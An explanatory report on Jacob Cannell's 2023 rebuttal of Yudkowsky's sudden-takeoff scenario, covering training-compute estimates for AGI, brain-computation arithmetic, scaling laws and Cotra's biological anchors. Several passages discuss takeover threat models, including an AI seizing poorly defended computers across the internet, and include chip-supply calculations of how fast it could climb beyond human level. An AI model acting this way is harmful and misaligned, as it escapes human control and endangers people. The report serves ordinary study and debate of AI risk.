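# Whether AGI needs GPT-4-level training compute, and whether neural networks improve themselves automatically during training

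## The two claims and the terms they use

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which an AI system improves its own design, uses the added ability to improve the design again, and soon far exceeds human ability. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether this could happen and how sudden it would be. Much of the disagreement is about how much computation it takes to produce an AI as capable as a person, and what such an AI could gain by working on itself. In April 2023 the engineer Jacob Cannell, who runs a marketplace for rented AI chips, took a position on both questions in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an essay arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky's views.

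Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had set out the sudden version in late 2008 in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is the participants' word for a very fast rise in an AI's ability. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI which rewrites its own thinking procedures uses each gain to find the next one, so progress either dies out or accelerates rapidly. He expected this acceleration to start in earnest once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. A companion post, *What I Think If Not Why* (2008), adds that a well-designed mind should need less data and fewer computing operations than a human, and that self-improvement would bring the AI close to the limits of its existing hardware.

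In Cannell's starker summary of the scenario, a team builds a human-level AI, the AI rewrites its source code, its efficiency rises by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and it kills everyone with nanotechnology within days or even hours. Yudkowsky did expect a fast foom, but he wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if it took two years. A good part of his position is therefore compatible with evidence against a jump over one weekend.

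Cannell made two claims against this picture, each in one sentence. The first, which this report calls the compute claim, is that human-level AI will need "GPT4 -ish levels of training compute" and superintelligence will need far more. The second, the learning claim, is that recursive self-improvement, in which each gain makes the next one easier to get, is "something that NNs mostly just do automatically", to the extent that it exists in neural networks at all. Cannell defended the compute claim at length in the essay, in the comments under it and in a follow-up later that month, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. Cannell barely elaborated on the learning claim, adding little more than a bracketed remark that the brain still does this better than artificial networks, so readers have to infer what the claim means.

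### Networks, training and inference

Cannell uses GPT-4, a neural network that OpenAI released in March 2023, as a yardstick. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter, and the weights store what the network has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a training algorithm feeds the network examples and, when the network makes mistakes, changes the weights to improve its performance. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one.

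A training run is the whole process of turning arbitrary starting weights into a finished model. It begins with pre-training on huge amounts of general data, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model to compute answers, which usually leaves its weights unchanged. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's inability to learn from experience as one of its limitations.

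If self-improvement means ordinary learning, GPT-4 improved itself during its training run and stopped when the run ended. In the comments, Cannell predicted that human-level AI would instead learn continuously, so its training would never really end.

The balance between training and inference compute has shifted since Cannell wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute longer when they are used (inference), and less from size alone. "Training compute" therefore has to cover all the computation that goes into producing a model, including post-training. It excludes inference compute, which the compute claim does not address.

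### Counting the computation

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is a total, whereas a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The two are often confused because their abbreviations are similar.

A rule of thumb gives the total for a language model. For each token of training text, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the algorithm works out how to change the weights. Hence

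training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a small network with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20, FLOP. A single chip performing 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed Cannell gives for a high-end chip of 2023, would need about 33 hours if it ran without pause.

The rule of thumb can't be applied to GPT-4 because OpenAI withheld the model's size, data, hardware and training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, instead estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware and the length of the run, and marks the figure as low-precision. The same chip would need more than 600 years to do that much computation. Epoch AI's figure for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from a published parameter count and dataset size and is marked as high-precision. With 405 billion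 parameters, the rule of thumb implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Where a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

An error of that size barely affects the compute claim, because "-ish" allows a wide range. Cannell assumed about 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. In the follow-up he put the requirement for human-level AI at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, based on an estimate of the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. By Epoch AI's figure, that range is from a twentieth to about five times GPT-4's training compute. He also thought GPT-4 itself fell somewhat short of human-level AI, and that a bit more compute or efficiency would be enough to reach it.

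Raw FLOP are an incomplete measure because training methods improve. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a stated date. If engineers in some later year could match GPT-4 with a tenth of the computation, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP that year would have an effective compute of 2 × 10^26 FLOP relative to 2023. The correction is large enough to affect practical estimates. Epoch AI declined to infer the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because algorithmic progress would have made the estimate too high.

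Cannell does not specify whether he means raw FLOP or effective compute. A human-level AI trained in 2030 on a hundredth of GPT-4's computation would refute his claim if he meant raw FLOP. It might be consistent with the claim if he meant effective compute, because the raw FLOP needed to reach a fixed amount of effective compute fall every year. In his follow-up he seems to mean raw FLOP, with the width of the range roughly accounting for differences in software.

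### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches a capable human across nearly all cognitive work. Cannell used the term less strictly. In one passage of the essay, current language models are already "AGI that can write poems and code"; elsewhere in the debate, GPT-4 is only a "proto-AGI", more broadly knowledgeable than any one person but worse than a human expert at solving new problems. The compute claim makes sense only with the stricter meaning, because under the looser one it would describe something that had already happened.

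Superintelligence is AI far above the best humans, which can mean either the best individual or humanity as a whole. Cannell uses the second meaning. He wrote in the comments that a superintelligence able to overpower humanity is almost by definition more intelligent than humanity, and his follow-up describes foom as a leap from the capability of one human to that of a civilisation. By this standard, the claim that superintelligence needs "far more" compute is almost true by definition, at least for anyone who accepts that intelligence requires computation. An AI that beats the best individual in every field is a much easier target, and whether it needs far more than GPT-4's compute is an open empirical question.

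### The scaling law

Cannell's confidence that compute governs capability rests on a regularity that engineers have found in training runs. For a given way of building and training networks,

error = floor + a × C^(−α).

Here "error" is the model's average prediction error, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. C is training compute. The constant a sets how much avoidable error there is at a given C, and the exponent α, a small positive number, sets how quickly that error falls as C increases. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in C would remove about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error.

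No model can remove the floor, because even a perfect reader could not fully predict text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives this split exactly, showing that the floor depends only on the task and that everything above it is in principle reducible. Its analysis also implies that extra computation must go into model size and data together, because expanding one far beyond the other brings no benefit. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) points out that the floor remains even with infinite model size and data, and that gains shrink as models approach it.

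GPT-4 was a demanding test of the law. OpenAI fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final error on a body of the company's own code, and the prediction was accurate. Most forecasts of how often GPT-4 would solve sets of programming problems were also accurate, although it did worse than forecast on the easiest set.

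Prediction error is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. OpenAI warned that certain abilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of a task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Capability can also jump while error falls smoothly. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. Cannell also overstated the law when he wrote that the intelligence obtained is proportional to the compute used. Each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the remaining avoidable error falls by the same fraction, which is a much smaller return than proportionality would imply.

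### How the claims fit together

As long as the architecture and the learning algorithm stay the same, so do a and α, and a better model needs a larger C. Yudkowsky describes an AI that finds a design with a smaller a or a larger α, and so gets a far better mind from the chips it already has. Cannell thinks there is little left to find. He argues that evolution and human engineers searched separately and both arrived at neural networks, so a design better by many orders of magnitude would have to lie in some isolated part of the design space that both searches missed. He allows for a few orders of magnitude of improvement in places, and expects that reaching powerful AGI would use up much of that.

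If he is right, nothing could cause the sudden jump. Capability depends on compute, AGI already takes a supercomputer, and superintelligence takes far more. The only self-improvement is the weight changes of ordinary training, which the scaling curve already includes, so no separate process could raise the AI's capability above the curve.

This also depends on the premise that an AI cannot quickly get vastly more computation. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky had considered a slowly improving AI that takes over badly defended computers across the internet and then begins runaway growth. Cannell replied with an estimate that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips in 2023, and that a million of them would deliver about 10^26 FLOP in a day. Suppose each level above human takes ten times the computation of the level below. If human level takes 10^26 FLOP, the next takes 10^27, and the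 AI would need more than a week even with every chip in the world. If human level takes only 10^24, the AI reaches the first level above it in about three hours and the second a little over a day later. Cannell grants perhaps three levels in a week, but his numbers give two and part of a third. The supply of chips is therefore a strong constraint on foom at the top of his range for AGI and a rather weak one at the bottom. He also expected the result to shift over time as that supply grew.

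Either claim could hold without the other. Suppose AGI does require a training run on the scale of GPT-4's, but the finished system is an excellent AI researcher and discovers a learning algorithm a thousand times more efficient. The compute claim is then true of the first AGI, but the learning claim is false, because the decisive gain came from deliberate redesign. Cannell's follow-up is hard to reconcile with the learning claim, because it describes recursive self-improvement as an AGI designing a better architecture or learning algorithm and then running a new training cycle, which is hardly automatic. When a commenter described a company staffed by artificial AI researchers who build their own successors, Cannell agreed with much of the description but insisted that large training runs would remain important.

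The opposite case is an AGI that needs very little computation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who still takes the scenario seriously, describes it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) as a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. Byrnes's version includes recursive self-improvement, but if learning took little enough compute, ordinary training might be enough. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of training against itself, without redesigning its own algorithm. Cannell replies that this took 5,000 specialised chips and far more games than any expert plays in a lifetime, and that Go is so simple that a tiny network can capture it, whereas ever larger networks keep doing better at modelling the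 real world. This reply depends entirely on the compute claim. If general intelligence took as little compute to learn as Go, a network that improved itself only in the automatic sense could still become unexpectedly capable within a week.

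## How much computation a human brain uses in a lifetime

Cannell's range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for human-level AI is based on the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. A child starts with little knowledge and becomes a capable adult within a few decades. If growing up is a kind of training run, the computation the brain performs over those years is the training compute of one general intelligence, and it gives a first guess at how much an artificial one would need. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* derives the range from this comparison in one short paragraph, so this section explains the steps.

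### From synapses to operations

A neuron is a brain cell that sends brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes reach other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each synapse has a strength that sets how much a spike excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, so it does roughly the same job as a weight in an artificial neural network. Cannell counts each spike crossing a synapse as one operation, in which the brain reads the stored strength, multiplies by it and adds the result to the receiving neuron's total.

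By Cannell's count an adult brain has around 2 × 10^14 synapses, and neurons fire about once a second on average, which makes roughly 10^14 operations per second. He adds these up over 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years:

10^14 operations per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 operations.

The cut-off age hardly matters, since stopping at 18 would remove less than half of the total. The bigger problem is that 10^23 looks too low. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and was plainly less capable than a person. Cannell responds that a chip needs many FLOP to reproduce one synaptic operation.

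The reason is that brain activity is sparse. Most neurons are silent at any given moment, and the synapses fed by a silent neuron do almost no work. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, is fast only at dense arithmetic, multiplying complete grids of numbers, including the zeros. If one input in a hundred is active, the brain does one multiplication where the chip does a hundred. Neurons can fire up to about 100 times a second, so a chip that recomputed every synapse at that rate would perform about 10^16 operations per second, or 10^25 over the 32 years.

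That factor of 100 is uncertain. In an exchange with Byrnes, Cannell put the dense equivalent at 10^17 operations per second, which would make the lifetime total 10^26 operations. He reasoned that each neuron connects to only a few of the others, so the grid would need at least ten cells for every real synapse. Software that skipped the cells containing zeros would lower the total.

### Memory traffic

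Brains and GPUs also differ greatly in how they access a network's weights. A synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place, so Cannell counts one memory operation for every arithmetic operation in the brain. Over a lifetime, that comes to 10^23 of each if one counts actual spikes, or 10^25 for the dense equivalent. A GPU has to fetch weights from separate memory. By Cannell's figures, a high-end GPU of 2023 performs 10^15 FLOP per second but only about 10^12 memory operations per second, each moving roughly a byte, so it can do about a thousand calculations in the time one memory operation takes.

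Developers work around this by training on many pieces of text at once, so that the chip applies each weight it fetches to a large number of tokens. Cannell estimates that GPT-4's training took perhaps 10^25 FLOP but only 10^22 memory operations. By these estimates, GPT-4's training used about as much arithmetic as a human brain does in a lifetime, but between ten and a thousand times fewer memory operations. A learner that takes in one experience at a time, as a person does, can't reuse each fetched weight in this way, so it would leave most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused.

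Cannell gives no formula for deriving his final range from these figures, but the top of the range is easy to reconstruct. A GPU needs 10^11 seconds for 10^23 memory operations, and in that time it could perform 10^26 FLOP. The same calculation for 10^25 memory operations gives 10^28 FLOP, far outside the range, so he must be only partly counting memory traffic. He says the width of the range depends mostly on how much memory speed turns out to matter.

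Byrnes thinks it matters little. He estimates that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, because a language model needs only about a gigabyte to hold the sort of knowledge that takes up perhaps a tenth of the cortex (the brain's outer layer). A gaming GPU could read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. Cannell agrees that the brain's information content is probably far below what its synapses could hold, but replies that a fast circuit is never also compact. In his example, a small neural network can encode a whole three-dimensional scene, but the computer has to run the entire network to work out a single point. A bulkier lookup structure lets the computer go straight to the few entries it needs.

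Byrnes replies that if the brain uses extra space to save computation, it should do more thinking per operation than GPT-3, but he estimates that GPT-3 does ten times more. His figure for GPT-3's computation is a bit low. At six FLOP per weight, one step of learning takes about 10^12 FLOP, roughly three times what he assumes, which reduces GPT-3's advantage to a factor of about three. With inputs this rough, that is close to even. GPT-4 is better evidence against counting memory traffic in full, because it reached what Cannell calls proto-AGI with at most a tenth of the brain's memory traffic.

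### What the synapse count might miss

Even a perfect count of the brain's computation supports Cannell's forecast for AI only if four other things are true. The count has to include the computation that matters for thinking and learning. Capability has to follow total training compute, at least among networks with a flexible enough design. The human brain has to be an ordinary primate brain made larger, with no special mechanism that engineers would have to discover. And AI developers have to be able to skip the evolutionary search that produced the brain's design.

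*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith wrote the report for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. His main method assumes that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses each second and allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent.

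Carlsmith's figures are for running a finished system, and he does not multiply them by the length of a lifetime. Multiplying them by Cannell's 10^9 seconds gives a plausible range of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and 10^15 FLOP per second becomes 10^24 FLOP. Cannell's sparse and dense rates both fall inside Carlsmith's range, so Cannell's starting point is not unusual. But the computation rate alone is uncertain by a factor of 10,000. Carlsmith also assumes that memory is plentiful, so any correction for memory traffic would be additional.

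The range of estimates is wide because neuroscientists don't know which of the brain's processes matter for computation. Besides spikes and synapses, chemicals that diffuse between cells, direct electrical connections, and supporting cells may all take part. Carlsmith reports that scientists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but that at the time of his report nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Even full access to the brain might not settle which processes matter. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied their field's standard methods to a simulated microprocessor, where they could observe and change anything, and still failed to recover how it processes information. An expert's estimate therefore depends heavily on whether they assume by default that a simple model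 of the neuron is enough or that all the biological detail matters.

David Dalrymple, one of the people Carlsmith consulted, raised the objection most relevant to training. Scientists often ignore the slow chemistry inside neurons because it cannot affect what a person does in the next fraction of a second. But learning is also slow, so that argument doesn't apply to it. Dalrymple guesses that each synapse needs about 1,000 FLOP per second once learning and memory are included. With 10^14 synapses and 10^9 seconds, that makes 10^26 FLOP, the top of Cannell's range.

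Cannell's general reply to higher figures is that the brain runs on about ten watts, and he thinks his numbers are already near the most that any ten-watt computer could do. This only partly answers Dalrymple, because it limits the number of operations the brain performs but not the number a chip would need to imitate the brain's chemistry. Byrnes's more useful response is that an AI need not imitate the chemistry at all. Similarly, one programmer struggled to make a 3-gigahertz computer reproduce a Super Nintendo exactly, although the console ran a thousand times slower. Yet 25-megahertz computers of the 1990s could play the same games well enough, because their software copied what the console did without simulating most of the workings of its circuits.

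### Brains and networks on one scale

Whether capability follows compute is something one can try to check. In 2022 Cannell drew up a table of 17 systems, eight of them brains or parts of brains and nine of them artificial networks. For each he estimated the operations it used while learning, the bits its connections could store, and the bits of data it took in. A selection:

| System | Operations while learning | Storage capacity (bits) | Data (bits) |
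|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 | 10^10 | 10^12 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^13 | 10^14 |
| VPT (plays Minecraft) | 5 × 10^22 | 3 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^12 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind language model) | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Human language areas | 10^24 | 10^14 | 6 × 10^10 to 10^15 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^16 |

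The animal figures are calculated the same way as the human one. A honey bee has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, so at 100 updates per synapse per second, its brain performs about 10^17 operations by maturity. Cannell concluded that the more a system computes while learning, the more capable and general it tends to be. He then projected the growth of training compute and gave a 75 percent chance of AGI by 2032.

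The order of the animals looks right, and the best comparisons between brains and networks involve a single ability. OpenAI's image model CLIP used about 10^21 operations, which is also Cannell's figure for the visual areas of a monkey's brain. He ranks CLIP between the monkey and human visual areas, which few people would find absurd.

However, the match between brains and networks depends heavily on the conversion to dense arithmetic. Cannell counts every brain at 100 updates per second. Using the average human firing rate of about one spike per second would lower every brain in the table by a factor of 100, but not the networks. The human brain would then be at 10^23, below GPT-3, and the pattern would fail in the most important case. Cannell used the lower count in his exchange with Byrnes, which gives 10^22 operations for the brain's language areas. GPT-3 used thirty times that amount,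 but only about a third of the table's figure for the same areas.

The capability ranking is also Cannell's own, though he asks readers to imagine that a committee of experts sorted the systems by intelligence. One commenter thought that Gato, a DeepMind network trained on games, conversation and robot control, was less capable than a lizard. Cannell, without looking up its training compute, put it closer to a raven. Lizards and ravens differ by a factor of more than a thousand in his full table, so two informed people could disagree by that much about one network.

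Cannell claims only a correlation, so he doesn't think a single network that doesn't fit would refute him. He expects that many models trained with more compute than a brain uses in a lifetime won't be called AGI, because they will have the wrong design, data or objective. As an example, his table includes the computers that ran the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which did the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in under five years, thousands of times the total for a human lifetime, without learning anything. Read this way, the lifetime total is a threshold below which AGI is unlikely, but it is much less useful for predicting which projects above it will succeed.

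A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* raised a different challenge. Einstein used no more computation than an average person but did far more for science, so better software alone seems able to make a large difference. Cannell replied that science rewards whoever makes a discovery first, so fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that human talent appears to level off. About 100 billion people have lived, and he sees no sign that any of them was ten times as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. This is decent evidence about variations on the human brain, but weak evidence about learning systems with a different design.

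### The cat and the Minecraft player

The table includes VPT, a network that OpenAI built to play the video game Minecraft. VPT first learned to imitate people from 70,000 hours of video, equal to about eight years of continuous play, and then improved through rewards. It can make diamond tools, which takes a long chain of steps. Its training used about 25 times the operations Cannell assigns to a cat and more than twice those assigned to a raven. Cannell judged its intelligence to be somewhere between the two animals, a little lower than its compute would suggest, and attributed the shortfall to its smaller capacity and simple design.

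Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who helped run a Minecraft competition for AI systems, disagreed. Cannell first wrote that VPT played as well as expert humans, but withdrew the claim after Shah called it "wildly false". Shah also rated VPT well below a cat.

Cats and VPT can't be compared directly on the same task, so Cannell proposed a thought experiment about a detailed game in which the player is a cat, with thousands of hours of recordings from cameras on real cats. He thought VPT's method could learn that game with a similar amount of compute. Cats mostly navigate, ambush and hunt, which he considered no harder than Minecraft, and he doubted that a cat's brain wired into Minecraft would ever obtain diamonds. Shah replied that most simulations are far less varied than the real world, and that if this one were equally varied, VPT's method would fall short of a cat. Shah also suspected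 that VPT had memorised the most common human strategies and was not especially good at planning. Cannell answered that many house cats see little more than the inside of one house, and that cats aren't great at inventing strategies either.

Cannell and Shah disagreed less about VPT than about the cat. Shah's competition let entrants start from VPT and adapt it to new Minecraft tasks, which would have been fairly easy if VPT really played like a person. Cannell gave about a 20 percent chance that anyone would win a particular award that year under the competition's rules, and 60 percent with another year and as much compute as VPT's original training. Shah found those numbers reasonable. Part of their remaining disagreement came from counting different abilities. Cannell credited much of a cat's physical skill to inborn brainstem circuits and didn't count that as something the cat has to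 learn. Shah had been thinking of the whole animal, and accepted that Cannell's ranking made more sense if those circuits didn't count.

Nobody built the cat game, so the argument was never settled. Replying to another commenter, Cannell granted that the cat's brain is more general than VPT and uses computation more efficiently. This counts against the lifetime estimate. If a cat gets more generality from one twenty-fifth of the operations, then each operation in a brain accomplishes more than one in a 2022 neural network, and such a network would need more operations than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match a person.

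### A large network with little data

Brains and language models also divide up their computation differently. The same total can pay for a large network with little data or a smaller one with a lot. By the age of 30 a person has heard, read and thought somewhat under 10^10 tokens' worth of words. If each of 10^14 synapses counts as a weight, the rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × 10^14 × 10^10 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP,

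which is inside Cannell's range, as is the total for Llama 3.1-405B. Yet the brain has about 250 times as many connections as that model and learns from about 1,500 times less text.

Cannell regards this as a choice about how to use compute. GPUs have little memory, about 100 gigabytes each in 2023 against perhaps 10 terabytes for a brain, so it would take a hundred of them to hold a network of the brain's size. Developers therefore build smaller networks and compensate by training them on more data. Cannell had attributed AlphaZero's success to the simplicity of Go, but a commenter objected that networks also beat the best humans at Dota 2, a much more complicated game. Cannell replied that one core of an ordinary processor can simulate the whole world of Dota 2, and suggested driving as a better test.

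Cannell also disputes the common view that networks need far more data than brains do. Words are a small part of what a person takes in. The eyes alone send the brain about 10^7 bits per second, or 10^16 bits over 30 years, which is about 2,000 times GPT-3's training text. He says a brain or network usually learns from about as many bits of data as it can store. This holds well for cats, humans and GPT-3, but less well for honey bees, whose data is a hundred times their capacity. It holds for the brain's language areas only if they learn from much more than language, because their capacity is over a thousand times the data they get from words alone.

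Compute may not move so freely between size and data. Under the scaling laws for current networks, both should increase together, and by that standard the brain is far too large for the amount of experience it gets. Carl Shulman, who also studies the future of AI, has argued that a network as big as the brain would ideally train for millions of years, but people die long before then. If so, the brain's split between size and data is inefficient, and a better-balanced AI could reach human level with less computation than a human lifetime uses. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the mismatch. He suspects that the brain learns differently from current networks, so their scaling laws may not apply to it even approximately. In that case, training a smaller network on more data might not make up for whatever the brain does better.

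### A scaled-up primate brain and evolution's search

The comparison with AI also assumes that the human brain has no special mechanism unknown to engineers, and Cannell argues that it has none. Its main parts exist in other mammals. It is about four times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and humans have a longer childhood in which to learn. Early humans evolved over roughly a million years, or 100,000 generations, which he considers long enough for the brain's size and growth to change but too short for new mechanisms to evolve. He thinks culture set humans apart. Once brains were good enough for language, each person could learn from a compressed record of what earlier people had found out, whereas an animal's knowledge mostly dies with it.

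The long-finned pilot whale is a difficulty for this account because it has about 3.7 × 10^10 neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number, but no technology. Cannell replies that these whales mature faster, so they train for less time, and that the open ocean offers few chances to use tools. He adds that a large brain is a relatively small burden for a huge animal, so its size is weaker evidence of what the brain achieves. Each of these points is plausible, but together they imply that surroundings and body size matter a good deal alongside compute.

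Some commenters replied that if humans are apes with somewhat larger brains, then a modest increase in computation once enormously changed what a species could do, and an AI slightly above human level might bring about another such change. Cannell answered that the change can happen only once, because a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't. A commenter objected that people still pass on very little of what they know, since most of a great scientist's intuition dies with the scientist, and that AI systems able to copy a whole mind would pass on much more. Cannell agreed that this intuition is lost but thought people already write down most of what is important.

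About 10^25 FLOP is enough to produce a competent adult only because earlier generations worked out what to teach. The lifetime estimate leaves out that effort, and AI developers can leave it out of their own estimates too, as long as they train on human writing.

Evolution's contribution is harder to leave out. Half a billion years of trial and error produced the structure and way of learning that a newborn's brain already has. Cannell answers partly that the genome is too small to hold the contents of more than a tiny brain, so nearly everything an adult knows must come from learning. That is true of knowledge, but a short set of instructions for building a brain can still take a very long search to find. The estimate therefore depends on his other answer, that engineers have already arrived at the same design.

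Neuroscience gives this some support. Researchers have found that the internal activity of language models predicts activity in people's language areas, and on some tests the best models explain all the variation that any model could. Cannell takes this as proof that brains and language models compute mostly the same things. Byrnes objects with a thought experiment in which the brain's visual areas work like a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of an image, but scientists have only ever built plain networks without this feature. They would find similar patterns in similar layers and conclude that the brain was a plain network. The difference they missed would show up mainly in how many examples each system needs to learn, which is also where people still seem to differ most from language models.

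Cannell accepts that AGI may need new algorithms as well as more compute. He expects the algorithms to be easy to find, since in his experience researchers have plenty of ideas but too little hardware to test them. Forecasters who think developers will have to redo more of evolution's work estimate that AGI will take much more compute.

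## Estimates that AGI needs far more or far less compute

Cannell's range assumes that a network can learn about as much as a brain from a similar amount of computation. Forecasters who reject that assumption get very different numbers. In the 2020 Open Philanthropy report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra gave the most weight to an estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, more than a billion times GPT-4's training compute. By contrast, Byrnes expects that someone with the right algorithm could train AGI on a single gaming graphics card.

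The "TAI" in Cotra's title stands for transformative AI, which she defines as AI that would raise the world economy's growth rate from roughly 3 percent a year to 30. She thinks a single model could do this only by replacing people across a wide range of jobs or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering, so her target is close to AGI. Her figures assume the algorithms of 2020, plus any improvements researchers could make in two to five years of work.

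### Brain-sized networks and horizon length

Three of Cotra's six estimates are based on a network designed like those of 2020 but scaled up to the size of a brain. She assumes that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and that the network would need ten times that, because she thinks human designs are less efficient than natural ones. At the usual ratio of computation to parameters, the network would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly the number of synapses in the brain.

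Larger networks need more examples. From earlier training runs, Cotra estimated that a network with P parameters needs about 1,700 × P^0.8 data points, which comes to 650 trillion for this one. The cost of each data point depends on what she calls the horizon length: how long the network has to run, on average, before the learning algorithm can tell whether a change to the weights helped. In predicting text the horizon is about a second, because the next word shows at once whether the guess was right. In running a company it could be months. Cotra counts this time in subjective seconds, meaning the amount of thinking a person does in a second, however fast the computer works. So

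training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points.

In Cotra's middle case, the typical horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. One data point takes 10^16 × 32,000 = 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so 650 trillion of them take 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra uses a range of values for each input, and her median for this case is lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Her median is 10^31 FLOP for short horizons, typically half a minute, and 10^38 FLOP for long ones, typically a year.

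In the middle case, these totals imply that the network would train for about 660 billion subjective years, while a person becomes competent in about 30. Cotra thought the evidence suggested that networks need far more experience than people. DeepMind's AlphaStar had trained for 400,000 subjective years on the strategy game StarCraft, while professional players train for a few years. GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language.

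Cotra concluded that the standard learning algorithm was too wasteful to pick up new skills on the job, and that researchers were unlikely to write a much better one by hand. They would instead have to train a network to become a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar with animals, but its feedback was slow because an animal's talent for learning shows up in how well it survives and reproduces over months or years. Cotra took that as a reason to expect long horizons.

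Cotra applied the formula to a modest example, an AI that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 10^11 FLOP per second and about 3 × 10^9 parameters. The result is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Training would have cost $200 million at 2020 prices, so she was not surprised that nobody had built such an AI.

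There are also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can approve or correct each step without waiting for the final result. A network can learn short reasoning steps separately and combine them into a long chain. Skills learned on tasks that last minutes may carry over to tasks that last days. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system beat strong human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

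Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and one of her calculations shows why. It assumes that a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent, and nobody had a measurement that could show which was right.

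### A lifetime, a genome and all of evolution

Cotra's other three estimates, or anchors, start from different biological quantities. She gave each of the six a probability of being roughly right:

| Anchor | Median, with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^27, later raised to 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
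| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

The lifetime anchor begins with the same kind of multiplication as Cannell's, 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra then raised it about a thousandfold. She argued that networks were already using far more data than one person sees, and that a network that runs less efficiently than a brain also tends to have more parameters, so it needs even more data. Babies may also be born with a head start, such as a feel for faces, physics and the structure of language. She also drew on an informal comparison of machines with their natural counterparts, which suggested that human-made things take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture.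 She admitted that choosing a thousand was somewhat arbitrary.

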